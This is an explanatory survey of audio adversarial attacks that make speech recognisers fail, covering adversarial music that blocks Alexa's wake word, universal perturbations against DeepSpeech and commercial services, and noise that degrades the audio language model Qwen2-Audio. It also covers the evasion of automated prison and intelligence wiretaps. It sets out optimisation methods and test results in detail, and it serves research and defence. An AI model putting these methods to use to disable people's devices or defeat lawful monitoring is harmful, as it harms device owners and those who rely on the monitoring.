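# Audio Adversarial Examples That Disable Voice Assistants or Defeat Automated Wiretapping

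## Speech recognisers, automated listening and untargeted attacks

A speech recogniser turns recorded speech into text, a task engineers call automatic speech recognition (ASR). Voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa rely on a recogniser to act on spoken commands, while prisons, intelligence agencies and makers of note-taking gadgets use recognisers to turn conversations into searchable text. Researchers have found that small, calculated changes to a sound can make a recogniser fail while people can still understand the speaker. An outsider can use such changes to stop someone else's voice assistant from working, and a speaker can use much the same technique to keep an automated wiretap from producing a usable transcript.

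### From a spoken command to an action

When someone says "Alexa, turn off the kitchen light", the microphone converts the sound into an electrical signal, which a converter samples into a long string of numbers. A small program on the device, the wake-word detector, checks those numbers for one word, and the assistant acts on speech or uploads it only after the detector fires. In *Adversarial Music*, Li, Qu and colleagues (2019) built their own copy of Alexa's detector, which checked for the six speech sounds of the name in order. They targeted the detector because it has to fit on cheap hardware and because manufacturers updated it far less often than the large recogniser in the data centre. The division of work between device and data centre may have changed since 2019.

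After the wake word, the full recogniser runs. *SoK* (Abdullah, Warren and colleagues, 2020), a survey whose title stands for "systematization of knowledge", describes the recogniser's stages. Preprocessing picks out the stretches that contain speech and filters out high frequencies. Feature extraction cuts the sound into overlapping frames, usually 20 milliseconds long, and reduces each frame to a short list of numbers. In the classic method, mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, a Fourier transform measures the energy at each frequency, a filter regroups the frequencies on the mel scale, a logarithm compresses the loudness, and a cosine transform keeps the components that carry most of the information. The mel scale, which imitates human hearing, follows m = 2595 log₁₀(1 + f/700), where f is the frequency in hertz, so going from 1,000 to 8,000 hertz multiplies m by less than three.

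Feature extraction deliberately discards information, which attackers can exploit. Different sounds can yield the same or nearly the same features, as Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021) point out in a competing survey also called *SoK* for short.

The acoustic model, nowadays a neural network, takes the features and assigns a probability to each possible character or speech sound in each frame. A decoder then turns these probabilities into words. Speakers stretch their sounds over many frames, so the raw output for "lock" may look like "ll-o-cckk", where the hyphens are blanks. *Audio Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes how one common family of recognisers merges repeated characters and then deletes the blanks. Many raw strings collapse to the same phrase, and the probability of the phrase is the sum of their probabilities. There are too many possible phrases to check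 them all, so the decoder usually follows only the most promising candidates, a procedure called beam search. A last component interprets the text as a command and carries it out, for example by switching off a light.

Newer systems combine these stages. *Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems for Mission-Critical Applications* (Huynh, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2022) describes the move from separately trained parts to "end-to-end" networks that learn the whole mapping from sound to text. *Whispering Under the Eaves* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2025), a study of a protection tool called AudioShield, also tested two recognisers built on large language models. An attack that exploits one stage of the older design therefore needs to be tested again on the newer ones.

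### From an intercepted call to a search result

An intercepted call goes through a similar process, but without a wake word or an action at the end. The interceptor copies the audio from the telephone network or a company's server and can feed all of it to a recogniser. *Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"* (Abdullah, Rahman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the recogniser then transcribes the audio and keyword searches of the transcript flag the calls that deserve attention.

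A voice identification system can process the same audio in parallel. It uses the same preprocessing and features as the speech recogniser but outputs a person's name or label instead of words. An attack that garbles a call's transcript may still leave the voices recognisable, and the identities of the two parties can be as revealing as anything they said.

### Where automated listening is in use

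Prison telephones are the best-documented case. LEO Technologies, a Texas company, began marketing a call-monitoring product named Verus in 2017. According to The Marshall Project (2025), a criminal justice news organisation, Verus uses Amazon's transcription service to flag keywords for staff, and at least three states used it during the pandemic to find calls that mentioned the coronavirus. Route Fifty's *AI on the line* (2021) adds that officers can switch between Spanish transcripts and English translations. The Star's *‘Scary and chilling’* (2021) reported that the jail in Suffolk County, New York, scanned as many as 600,000 minutes of calls a month, which would take about sixty people listening full-time.

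The practice has since spread. The Marshall Project found that many large prison telephone companies now include AI monitoring by default. Prison Legal News' *An AI Model from Securus Aims to Expand Phone Call Monitoring* (2025) reports that one of them, Securus, began in 2023 to build tools from its archive of recorded calls to detect talk of crime in live ones. Correctional News' *Federal Bureau of Prisons Selects Leo Technologies for 5-Year, $106 Million Contract* reports that the US Federal Bureau of Prisons asked in 2025 for technology to transcribe, translate and analyse communications across its 120 institutions, and then chose Verus.

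In July 2026 LEO Technologies added voice identification, meant to catch prisoners who make calls using someone else's identification number. Its product page offers to identify people "even when they don't want to be identified". The Next Web's *A new AI listens to every prison call* contrasts this phrase with the company's assurance that qualified humans review every finding. Correctional News' *LEO Technologies Launches Verus Voice AI Tool to Detect PIN Abuse* (2026) is based on the company's press release, so it is good evidence that the product is on sale but weak evidence of how well it works.

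The public record on intelligence agencies is older and has larger gaps. In 2015 The Intercept reported on documents from Edward Snowden, a former contractor of the US National Security Agency (NSA). Statewatch's *USA- NSA* quotes the central finding, that the agency could turn phone calls into rough transcripts and phonetic representations that analysts can search and store. Democracy Now! reported that analysts had boasted of a "Google for Voice" nearly a decade earlier, and that the documents suggest the agency often used the technology on calls in Iraq, Afghanistan and Mexico. The Benton Institute's *How the NSA Converts Spoken Words Into Searchable Text* explains that before the agency had this technology, it could cover only a tiny share of the traffic because a person had to listen.

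The NSA is suspected of transcribing Americans' calls in bulk, but the documents don't establish whether it does. Jennifer Granick, quoted in Stanford CIS's *How the NSA Converts Spoken Words Into Searchable Text*, claimed only that the agency would be able to do it and that the public would have no way of knowing.

The Guardian and +972 Magazine reported in August 2025 that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, had stored enormous numbers of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. CTech repeats a figure of about 8,000 terabytes. Lawfare describes the findings in terms of storage, but OECD's *Microsoft Cloud and AI Tools Used in Israeli Mass Surveillance* (2025), an entry in a register of AI incidents, also records that the unit processed the calls with AI techniques to identify threats. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, responded that the company does not provide technology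 for mass surveillance of civilians. The storage is well attested, and some machine analysis is reported. It is plausible that a speech recogniser transcribed all the calls, but this remains an inference.

Meeting note-takers and wearable recorders differ from other automated listeners because someone in the conversation brings them along. In 2020, Abdullah, Warren and colleagues listed conference transcription among the ordinary uses of speech recognisers. By 2026, people could wear a recorder on a wrist or shirt. For the CNN report *AI devices that see, listen and record*, Eadicicco wore Amazon's Bee wristband, Plaud's NotePin S and Meta's camera glasses for several months, at the office and among friends. After she mentioned during a board game that she was moving, the Bee app reminded her to book movers. It also incorrectly described her as anxious about the move.

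All three devices have a light that signals recording. A lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, quoted in EPIC's *Fast and Company*, objects that the light on such devices is small and that bystanders may not notice it or know what it means. The wearer's consent is clear enough, but whether other people have consented is an open question.

### Adversarial examples, targeted and untargeted

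An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered by calculation so that a model gets it wrong while a person notices little or no difference. The alteration itself is the perturbation. Let x be the original recording, f the recogniser, y = f(x) the correct transcript, and x' the altered recording. Jin and colleagues give the two standard goals as follows:

- untargeted: f(x') ≠ y
- targeted: f(x') = t, where t is a wrong text that the attacker has chosen

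Both must satisfy d(x, x') ≤ ε, where d is some measure of the distance between the two recordings and ε is the largest change allowed.

Choosing d is harder for sound than for pictures, because the same numerical change can be inaudible in one part of a recording and obvious in another. Carlini and Wagner compared the peak of the perturbation with the peak of the speech, in decibels. In their first experiment, they succeeded every time in making DeepSpeech, an open-source recogniser, output a phrase they had picked. The perturbations averaged 31 decibels below the speech, which is about 3% of its peak amplitude. They likened this gap to the difference between a quiet room and a person talking.

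To find such a perturbation, the attacker sets up an optimisation problem. In the targeted case it is to choose the perturbation δ that minimises

ℓ(f(x + δ), t) + c·‖δ‖

where the loss ℓ shrinks as the output approaches the chosen text t, and c sets the price of a louder perturbation. Training a neural network means solving a problem of much the same form, so the same tools work: compute which small change to the sound lowers the total, make that change, and repeat. For an untargeted attack the attacker flips the sign of ℓ and puts the correct transcript y in place of t. The procedure then pushes the output away from y in whatever direction is cheapest.

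Untargeted attacks are easier than targeted ones because any sound that produces a chosen wrong text also produces a wrong text, while the reverse rarely holds. Abdullah, Warren and colleagues use the word "lock" as their example. An attacker who wants "open" must change the audio a lot, one who would accept "clock" can change it less, and one who would accept anything except "lock" can make the smallest change that causes an error. Carlini and Wagner found that each extra character in the target phrase required roughly 0.1 decibel of additional distortion.

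The same two authors saw little value in untargeted attacks, since making a recogniser write "test sentense" for "test sentence" meets the definition but does little to help an attacker. Untargeted attacks can still be useful when the goal is to keep an assistant silent or help a call escape a keyword search. Unlike opening a stranger's garage door, which takes exact words, these goals only require enough of the right words to go missing. Abdullah, Rahman and colleagues make this argument for a dissident on a tapped line, who has no need to choose what the transcript contains. The argument requires a stricter test of success than f(x') ≠ y, which a single wrong letter can satisfy, and studies of wiretapping usually add one.

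### What the attacker knows, and how the sound travels

An attacker with white-box access, which Carlini and Wagner assumed, knows the model's structure and parameters and can compute the best perturbation directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker does not know the internals but may still be able to submit sounds and read the resulting transcripts. A caller on a tapped line has even less access, because the caller cannot query the eavesdropper's recogniser and knows only that a machine will capture and transcribe the call. Abdullah, Warren and colleagues call this the no-box setting.

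Attackers usually try to get round this by computing the perturbation on a surrogate model they own and hoping it transfers to the model they cannot inspect. A few years ago, researchers openly disagreed about whether such perturbations transfer. Abdullah, Warren and colleagues found that optimisation-based attacks almost never transferred between speech recognisers, even between two copies of one system trained with identical settings. Chen and colleagues replied with examples that did transfer, including from DeepSpeech to a commercial Microsoft service, and attributed earlier failures to target phrases that had left only weak traces in the sound.

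The two results differ less than they appear to. Attacks that aim for an exact phrase tend to fail on a different model unless they are deliberately designed to transfer, while general transcription errors transfer more easily. Jin and colleagues use this by optimising their perturbation towards a fixed phrase on the surrogate, then counting any sufficiently wrong transcript from the other recognisers as a success.

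An attack's success depends as much on how the sound reaches the recogniser as on the model. In an over-the-line attack, the recogniser receives the altered file as a digital signal, with nothing lost. In an over-the-air attack, a loudspeaker plays the file and a microphone picks it up, with echoes, background noise and imperfect equipment in between. A telephone network adds compression, lost packets and uneven delay. Li and colleagues tried several published digital attacks against Alexa and Siri over the air, and both assistants still transcribed the speech correctly. Success over the line is therefore weak evidence that an attack will work over the air.

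### Two threat models

A threat model states who is acting against whom, with what means and to what end. For the two uses of untargeted attacks it looks like this:

| | Disabling a voice assistant | Spoiling an automated wiretap |
|---|---|---|
| Who speaks | The assistant's user | A party to a private conversation |
| Who alters the sound | An outsider, by adding a sound to the room | The speaker, usually through software on the phone or computer |
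| Who runs the recogniser | The assistant's maker | The eavesdropper |
| Who must notice little or nothing | The user and others in the room | The person at the other end, who has to understand every word |
| Who is harmed | The user, who loses the use of the device | The eavesdropper and, where the monitoring is lawful, people who depend on it |
| What counts as success | The assistant fails to wake or gets the command wrong | The transcript is too wrong to search or to read |

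Abdullah, Rahman and colleagues call the caller the "attacker" and the owner of the surveillance system the "defender". Jin and colleagues describe nearly the same situation with a "user", a "protection service provider" and an "eavesdropper". These terms can mislead, because neither set settles who is in the right. The Bureau of Prisons wants call transcripts to find gang coordination, smuggling and human trafficking, and a method that hides a dissident's call from a government would hide calls about those crimes equally well.

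The speaker's own software has access to the speech before it leaves the device, so it can tailor the change to that speech. An outsider in the room cannot know what the user will say and therefore needs a universal perturbation, a single sound computed in advance that causes errors on most speech it is mixed with.

An attack on a voice assistant has succeeded once the assistant misses the command, but an eavesdropper with a spoiled transcript still has the audio. They can run another recogniser on it, even years later when better ones may exist, or give it to a person, who will understand it because the method is designed to keep speech intelligible to humans. (A microphone jammer instead plays sound into a room to damage the recording itself.) The caller gains a chance that the first automatic pass will not flag the call. This is useful when there are too many calls for people to listen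 to the unflagged ones, but much less useful when the caller is already under suspicion.

### Measuring errors and sound quality

The standard measure of a transcript is the word error rate (WER). Huynh and colleagues give the formula:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of words the recogniser substituted, D the number it dropped, I the number it added, and N the number of words the speaker said. If someone says "turn off the kitchen light" and the transcript reads "turn of the chicken light", two of the five words have been substituted, so the WER is 2/5, or 40%. An empty transcript has a WER of 100%. The rate can exceed 100% because added words also count as errors. If the recogniser outputs eight wrong words for a five-word command, the WER is 160%.

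The character error rate (CER) applies the same formula to characters. Changing "off" to "of" takes one deletion, and changing "kitchen" to "chicken" takes four edits, which makes 5 errors in 26 characters counting spaces, or about 19%. The two rates can lead to different conclusions about the same attack. Jin and colleagues report a protection success rate, the share of clips with a CER of at least 50%, and by that standard this example is a failed protection. But error rates are an imperfect proxy for what either party cares about. A search for "kitchen" would miss this transcript, and an assistant would find no lamp called "chicken light" to switch off, though a search for "light" would still find the transcript.

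Word error rates measured after an attack need to be compared with the rates on unaltered audio. In Jin and colleagues' tests, the four commercial services had word error rates between 2.6% and 4.1% on unaltered clips, so their ordinary mistakes would explain little of a 40% rate after an attack.

To measure the effect on human listeners, researchers mostly report sound quality. The mean opinion score is the average of listeners' ratings of a clip, from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent). Listening tests are slow and expensive, so many studies use NISQA, a machine estimate on the same scale. Mittag, Naderi and colleagues (2021), in *NISQA*, trained a neural network to predict listeners' ratings from the degraded recording alone, without the clean original. They tested it on 232 clips of real phone calls from places such as cafés, moving cars and subway stations. Across the 58 recording conditions,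 its estimates had a correlation of 0.90 with listeners' average ratings and a typical error of about a third of a point.

That is good performance on poor telephone connections, the problem the model was built for. Its training data contained packet loss, compression, clipping and background noise, which differ from a perturbation computed to defeat a recogniser. Neither score measures comprehension, since a hissing recording can score 2 without losing any words and a smooth artificial voice can score 4 with a word missing. To find out whether people still understand an altered clip, an experimenter has to ask them to write down what they heard.

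## Sounds that stop a voice assistant hearing its wake word or commands

An outsider can disable a voice assistant by making its wake-word detector miss the wake word or its recogniser garble the command that follows. Three research groups published the basic methods in 2019, and much of the detailed evidence still dates from that year.

### Guitar music against the wake-word detector

Li and colleagues chose the rarely updated wake-word detector partly because the recogniser behind it seemed a hopeless target. They cite Björn Hoffmeister's keynote at an Alexa science event in May 2019 for the claim that voice assistant teams retrain the recogniser very often, so an attack that works on one version may fail on the next.

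Outsiders cannot inspect Alexa's detector, but three papers published between 2016 and 2018 described its architecture in enough detail to copy. In the copy, four layers extract features from the frequencies in the sound, and a narrow layer compresses them. The network then joins the results from neighbouring moments to cover a stretch of sound long enough to hold the word, and six more layers classify whether the word was "Alexa".

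The researchers trained this network on large public speech collections and then on a small set of their own. Ten people, six of them non-native speakers of English, each said "Alexa" ten times in as many different ways as possible. The researchers then varied the speed, tempo and volume of these 100 recordings to produce 2,000. In a real room, the copy detected 91% of spoken wake words, and an actual Amazon Echo detected 92%. If the two models also have the same architecture, they probably share some weaknesses, though similar accuracy doesn't prove it. Li and colleagues called their attack "grey-box" for this reason.

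They also wanted a sound that people in the room would accept. Earlier attacks had mostly allowed any change to the waveform as long as it stayed small. This one could only use notes on a synthetic guitar, generated by the Karplus-Strong algorithm, a method from the early 1980s for imitating plucked strings. The computer fills a short buffer of D samples with random noise, then produces each new sample by averaging two neighbouring samples from about one buffer-length earlier:

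y[n] = γ · (y[n − D] + y[n − D + 1]) / 2

The decay factor γ makes the note fade. The averaging weakens the high frequencies first, much as in a real string, and the length of the buffer sets the pitch. At 16,000 samples per second, a buffer of about 36 samples gives the A at 440 hertz.

Because the music changes smoothly with the pitch and volume of each note, an optimiser can work out how a small change in either affects the detector. Li and colleagues fixed the length of the notes and let the optimiser adjust the rest. If θ stands for all the pitches and volumes and δ_θ for the resulting music, the task is to choose the θ that maximises

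E[ L_wake(f(t(x + δ_θ)), y) − α · L_η ]

Here x is a recording, y is the correct answer ("Alexa" or not), f is the copied detector and L_wake is the size of its error. The function t simulates a room, with its echoes, and E takes the average over many recordings and many rooms. Researchers use this averaging, called "expectation over transforms", to try to produce a sound that still works in conditions the attacker cannot predict. When Li and colleagues left out the simulated rooms, the music no longer worked on the real device.

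The last term, L_η, penalises music that rises above the masking threshold, the level below which a louder sound hides a fainter one at nearby frequencies. But speech can mask the music only while someone is speaking, and in the tests the music was often loud enough for anyone to hear. At best, people would take it for ordinary background music. Li and colleagues call it inconspicuous but report no listening test.

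### What happened to a real Echo

With the music playing, the Echo's recall, the share of spoken wake words it detected, fell from 92% to 10% across 100 samples. The copied detector's recall fell from 91% to 9% in the same room.

A longer series of tests varied the volume and the distances. A man and a woman each said "Alexa" five times in every arrangement, at about 70 dBA (decibels weighted to match human hearing), in a home with a background level of 20 dBA. They stood between 1.3 and 3.1 metres from the Echo, and a laptop played the music from three different distances. Added up over the speakers' positions, the Echo woke this many times out of 90 attempts:

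| Volume of the music | Music 1.4 m from the Echo | Music 1.9 m from the Echo | Music 2.3 m from the Echo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 dBA | 0 | 6 | 14 |
| 60 dBA | 0 | 10 | 17 |
| 50 dBA | 15 | 22 | 25 |
| 40 dBA | 33 | 35 | 39 |

When the music was as loud as the speech, the Echo woke in 7% of attempts. Music at 60 dBA, about a third of the speech's amplitude, was nearly as effective, and the Echo woke in 10% of attempts. At 40 dBA the Echo woke in 40% of attempts, so most still failed. The researchers saw no useful effect below that level.

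To check whether any music at this volume would confuse the device, Li and colleagues played three other sounds at 70 dBA from 2.3 metres away, the position where their attack was weakest. The Echo woke in 89 of 90 attempts during random tunes from the same synthesiser, in 86 during random single notes, and in 89 during popular guitar pieces from YouTube. It had woken in only 14 during the adversarial music. This comparison is the best evidence in the study because it rules out loudness and guitar timbre as explanations.

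When the music started a second after the wake word, the Echo woke every time. Music that started a second before the wake word blocked all 90 attempts, and music on a continuous loop blocked 86. An attacker therefore has to keep the music playing, which gives the owner plenty of time to notice it and turn it off.

These results come from one home and two voices. The researchers also tried two other sets of loudspeakers but reported only results from the laptop, which worked best. The pattern in the table is consistent enough that the effect was almost certainly real in 2019, but differences of a few wake-ups between cells mean little. At the same distance and volume, the Echo woke 14, 4 or 0 times out of 90, depending on how the music started.

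One of Li and colleagues' headline results is that the Echo's F1 score fell from 92.5% to 11.0%. The F1 score combines recall with precision, the share of wake-ups that were correct. Precision was 11%, which, taken literally, means about eight false wake-ups for every correct one. Yet they also write that false positives were relatively uncommon, and it is difficult to see how both can be true.

An assistant uploads nothing unless it wakes, so a guest who distrusts a smart speaker could in principle protect their privacy by playing the music. An owner has less need of it, since switching the microphone off is simpler and more reliable. Recall measures how often the device wakes when someone says its wake word, but the guest also needs to know how often it wakes by mistake, and the evidence on that is unclear. Mistakes are fairly easy to provoke. *A Practical Survey on Emerging Threats from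 AI-driven Voice Attacks* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2023) found that an Echo woke every time to the made-up word "ileqsar". If the music also suppressed such mistakes, it would help the guest, but if it caused new ones, the device would upload more of the conversation.

### One sound for any command

If the assistant hears its wake word, an attacker can still try to disrupt the command, but needs a universal perturbation. Researchers had already found such perturbations for image classifiers when Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues (2019) looked for one for speech in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Recognition Systems*.

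The target was DeepSpeech, the open-source recogniser that Carlini and Wagner had attacked a year earlier, and the researchers had full access to it. Let C(x) be the recogniser's transcript of a clip x, and v the universal perturbation. They wanted a v such that

P[ CER(C(x), C(x + v)) > 0.5 ] ≥ δ, with every sample of v smaller than ε

Adding v must change more than half the characters of the transcript for at least a share δ of all clips. The comparison is with DeepSpeech's own transcript of the clean clip, not with what the person said, so mistakes DeepSpeech would have made anyway don't count towards the attack's success.

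The search starts from silence and works through a training set of 5,000 clips. For each clip, the program adds the current v and checks the transcript. If more than half the characters have already changed, it moves on. Otherwise it looks for the smallest extra sound r that would spoil this clip too, by minimising

c · ‖r‖² − CTC(f(x + v + r), C(x))

CTC (connectionist temporal classification) is the standard training loss for recognisers of DeepSpeech's type. It is large when the recogniser assigns a low probability to the original transcript. Because of the minus sign, the objective favours sounds that make that transcript improbable, while the first term penalises loudness. The program adds r to v, caps each sample at ε, and goes on to the next clip. It repeats the pass until v makes the recogniser mistranscribe enough of a separate set of clips.

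The loudness limit ε determines most of the result. On clips that had played no part in the search, the attack succeeded this often:

| Peak of the perturbation relative to the speech | Success on DeepSpeech | Success on a WaveNet recogniser |
|---|---|---|
| −38 dB | 72% | 27% |
| −36 dB | 80% | 31% |
| −32 dB | 89% | 42% |
| −30 dB | 88% | 63% |

At −32 dB, the perturbation has about 2.4% of the speech's peak amplitude, and the average character error rate was 111%. Random noise with the same maximum amplitude succeeded far less often. Neekhara and colleagues take this difference as support for an idea from research on images, that the points where a network switches from one answer to another lie in similar directions for many different inputs, so one well-chosen perturbation can change the answer for most of them.

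The last column of the table shows how well the sound transferred to a recogniser with a different architecture, which the researchers had not used in the search. Transfer improved steadily with loudness, even after the effect on DeepSpeech had levelled off. Someone attacking an unknown recogniser therefore has a reason to play the sound louder than DeepSpeech requires, although this makes it easier to hear.

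Neekhara and colleagues did all of this by feeding audio files directly to the speech recognizer. Their program added a sound about nine seconds long to each file, starting at the first sample. An outsider playing the sound through a loudspeaker has no way to align it this precisely.

### Unknown words at unknown times

Gong, Ramos and colleagues (2019) addressed the timing problem in *AudiDoS*. In their scenario, a phone near the assistant repeatedly plays a faint sound that has to work whatever the user says and whenever they start speaking.

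They built on Fast Feature Fool, another method from image recognition, which ignores the transcript and attacks the inner layers of the network. In a trained network, each layer passes useful information to the next because some of its neurons respond to a given sound and others don't. If nearly all of them respond, the next layer can't tell one word from another. The method therefore searches for a perturbation ε that minimises

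L(ε) = −log( l₁(x + ε) · l₂(x + ε) · … · l_K(x + ε) )

where l_k is the average strength of the responses in layer k. Because the formula multiplies the layers together, the perturbation gains little from exciting one layer while leaving another quiet.

Gong and colleagues made two changes for sound. During the search, they repeatedly rotated the perturbation by a random amount, moving a piece from the end to the beginning, so that the result would not depend on a particular alignment with the speech. They also halved its amplitude from time to time, because otherwise the search tends to go straight to the loudness limit and stay there without trying many quieter perturbations.

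The first target was a classifier that sorts one-second clips into 35 words such as "on", "off" and "stop". For the over-the-air test, a phone and then a portable speaker played 100 recorded words on an office desk, about 30 centimetres from a laptop running the classifier, while a second phone next to the laptop played the attack. The share of words that the classifier got wrong was as follows:

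| Setting and loudness limit | No attack | Random noise | AudiDoS, synchronised | AudiDoS, not synchronised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over the line, −33 dB | 3.4% | 24.2% | 75.3% | 63.2% |
| Over the line, −27 dB | 3.4% | 30.7% | 87.3% | 78.0% |
| Over the air, words from a phone, −33 dB | 37% | 37% | – | 68% |
| Over the air, words from a portable speaker, −33 dB | 20% | 36% | – | 72% |
| Over the air, words from a phone, −27 dB | 37% | 48% | – | 78% |
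| Over the air, words from a portable speaker, −27 dB | 20% | 48% | – | 74% |

At −33 dB, about 2% of the peak amplitude of the speech, AudiDoS made the classifier get most words wrong even without synchronisation. It beat random noise by 39 percentage points.

The attack accounts for only about half of the paper's headline figure, a 78% error rate over the air. That figure comes from the louder setting, where the classifier was already wrong 37% of the time without an attack because of the poor loudspeaker, the microphone and the room. Assuming the words it misheard anyway stayed misheard, the attack spoiled 41 of the remaining 63 words in every 100, or about 65%, while random noise spoiled 11, or 17%. The same calculation for the portable speaker gives 68% for the attack and 35% for random noise, so the attack was more effective than noise in both settings.

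The desk setup also differs from a living room. The speech came from only 30 centimetres away, which made it easier than usual to classify, but the attacking phone was right beside the laptop, which made the attack easier too. The decibel values describe the digital files, and the relative loudness of the two sounds at the microphone depended on the volume settings and distances. Gong and colleagues concede that people very close to the phone could hear a noise if they knew what to listen for. The attacker also had complete knowledge of the classifier, which had to choose one of 35 words and was much simpler than a commercial assistant.

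They also tested AudiDoS on DeepSpeech2, a recogniser that can output any text, but the results are weak evidence for the attack because random noise did almost as well. On recordings of audiobooks, AudiDoS at −34 dB raised the word error rate to 98% without synchronisation. Random noise at the same level raised it to 86%, and noise 6 dB louder raised it to 93%. On recordings of TED talks, the recogniser got 38% of words wrong when the audio was clean and about 93% wrong with faint random noise, so it would be useless in a kitchen even without an attack.

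The character error rates are more informative because they have not reached their maximum. On the audiobooks at the quieter level, they were 8% without an attack, 49% with random noise and 70% with AudiDoS. Gong and colleagues suggest that a weak recogniser is more vulnerable to any disturbance. If so, success against a fragile model from 2019 is poor evidence about a more robust one, and attacks have to be retested as recognisers get better at handling noise.

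### From open models to commercial assistants

Neekhara, Gong and their colleagues all had direct access to the target model. Commercial assistants don't offer that, and many don't return any information that an attacker could use to refine a sound. In *AdvDDoS*, Ge, Zhao and colleagues (2023) tried to make a universal perturbation that would work on commercial systems without sending them any test queries.

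Ge and colleagues put the traces of a particular phrase into the perturbation. A conventional universal perturbation pushes the surrogate model away from the right answer in whatever direction is easiest, and that direction may work only on that model. The features of a real phrase are more likely to affect every recogniser, since all of them are trained to recognise speech. To build the perturbation, they worked backwards from the features of a target phrase to a sound that produces them. Jin and colleagues describe this as a two-stage method that inverts mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, the classic speech features.

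Ge and colleagues tested the method on the transcription services of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, and on three voice assistants: Apple's Siri, Google's assistant and one from the Chinese company iFlytek. On Tencent's service the word error rate reached 83%, up to 61.56% better than conventional universal perturbations. This is much stronger evidence than a result on an open model, because the researchers had no access to Tencent's recogniser. However, the result is for a transcription service and does not measure how often an assistant in a room would get a command wrong.

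Jin and colleagues, whose own system outperformed AdvDDoS on four commercial services, say that a perturbation has to be fairly large to work on any speech, and that AdvDDoS adds enough noise to make the altered audio conspicuous. That might matter less to an outsider, who mainly needs nobody to find the loudspeaker, than to a caller.

Later in 2023, Wang and colleagues reached a more sceptical conclusion after testing published attacks on Siri, Alexa, Google's assistant, Samsung's Bixby, Microsoft's Cortana and commercial transcription services. Some of the attacks used perturbations designed to mix with a user's live command. These had worked on the models their inventors had computed them for, but they failed both over the line and over the air on the commercial systems, which still transcribed the user's real words.

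The conflict with AdvDDoS is probably smaller than it looks. The live perturbations that Wang and colleagues describe relied on knowledge of the model, while Ge and colleagues designed theirs to transfer to other models. Wang and colleagues usually tried ten samples per system, which is enough to show that an attack is unreliable but would miss one that works occasionally. Their results make it hard to believe that an arbitrary universal perturbation from the research literature would stop a commercial assistant, but they don't settle whether one built for transfer would.

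Wang and colleagues also tested a much cruder form of interference, playing ordinary white noise at various volumes while replaying the owner's wake phrase. When the speech was at least 15 dB stronger than the noise, every assistant woke reliably. When it was only 5 dB stronger, meaning the noise had a little over half the amplitude of the speech, Siri woke 20% of the time, Google's assistant 70% and Bixby never. They suspect that manufacturers deliberately make assistants reject commands in noisy surroundings to prevent accidental activation.

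So an outsider who doesn't mind being heard may be able to use white noise instead of computing an adversarial sound. Everyone in the room will notice white noise at that level, though, and the owner can find the source or use a button instead. An adversarial sound is worth computing only if it works more quietly than ordinary noise or is better disguised. The comparison with real guitar music is therefore important in the Echo experiment, and an attack tested without such a comparison is difficult to judge.

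*Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2024) reports a 100% success rate over the air against commercial voice-control devices, with speech only about 16 dB stronger than the perturbation on average. But Jin and colleagues classify the attack as transferable, not universal, so an attacker could prepare a recording that a device will misinterpret but could not use that recording to disrupt whatever the device's owner says.

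### Assistants built on large language models

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether an outsider's sound can stop a voice assistant that runs on a large language model and was on sale in 2025 or 2026. Jin and colleagues included three voice assistants in tests they published in 2025, but they used speech that their software had altered, and a bystander can't alter the user's voice before it leaves the user's mouth.

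The closest experiment used an open model. Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2025), in *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, attacked Qwen2-Audio, a language model that takes sound as input. Its first part, F, turns the sound into a large table of numbers, which the language model then reads in place of text. The researchers searched for a noise δ that moves this table as far as possible from where it would otherwise be:

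maximise ‖F(x + δ) − F(x)‖, with every sample of δ no larger than ε

Like AudiDoS, the attack needs no transcript and ignores the last part of the system, which saves a lot of computation. In each round, the program left a random half of the numbers out of the calculation. Otherwise, the search might have pushed a few numbers to extreme values and left the rest unchanged.

The researchers computed one noise from 100 clips of audiobooks and tested it over the line on 2,000 others, asking the model for a transcript. They took the model's transcript of the clean clip as the correct one, as Neekhara and colleagues had done. The average word error rates were:

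| Maximum amplitude of the noise (full scale = 1) | Random noise | Adversarial noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 21% | 28% |
| 0.1 | 21% | 55% |

Gong and colleagues had tested DeepSpeech2 on the same collection of audiobooks with random noise of the same maximum amplitude, 0.01, and found a word error rate of 86%. The two studies compute the rate differently, but that can hardly explain the gap. Qwen2-Audio transcribes speech with faint noise much more accurately than the 2019 model did, and adversarial noise at that level adds only seven points to its error rate. The attack does serious damage only at ten times that amplitude. Judging by the levels Gong and colleagues measured on these audiobooks, noise that loud is about 14 dB below the peak of the speech, or a fifth of its amplitude, and people would hear it easily.

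The standard deviations are several times larger than the averages, which can only happen if a few clips went extremely wrong while many others changed little. The researchers therefore add a measure based on perplexity, which is high when the model assigns its own output a low probability. They count a clip as a success if its perplexity exceeds that of 99% of clean clips. The louder adversarial noise succeeded on 63% of clips and random noise on 17%. This measure can miss clips where the model assigns a high probability to a wrong output.

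Sadasivan and colleagues tested the noise over the air by playing it from a Chromebook along with 25 recorded sentences and recording the result on an iPhone. They had prepared the noise for this by shifting it in time, adding further noise and blanking out random frequency bands during the search. Average perplexity was about 1 for clean speech, 3 with random noise and 14 with the adversarial noise. Telling the model in advance to ignore background noise only reduced the last figure to 12. In one published example, the model transcribed "Peter, crouching in the front seat, saw nothing" as "Peter, look at the front of this dino." They don't give a word error rate for these recordings, so it is hard to say how many commands would have failed.

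The attackers again had full access to the model. Such access is more realistic than it used to be, since a company can build a product on an open model that anyone can download. Attackers don't have that access when an assistant's maker keeps the model private.

Other parts of a voice system may also have weaknesses. Some devices clean up speech before they pass it on, and Schwarzer, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* that barely audible noise could make four noise-suppression models output gibberish, including in simulated over-the-air conditions. Noise made for one of these models did not work well on another. An attacker can also try to waste a model's computing time. In *Never Stop Speaking*, Cheng, Xiang and colleagues (2026) made open speech models produce answers that ran to the maximum length, though this took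 a separate calculation for each recording.

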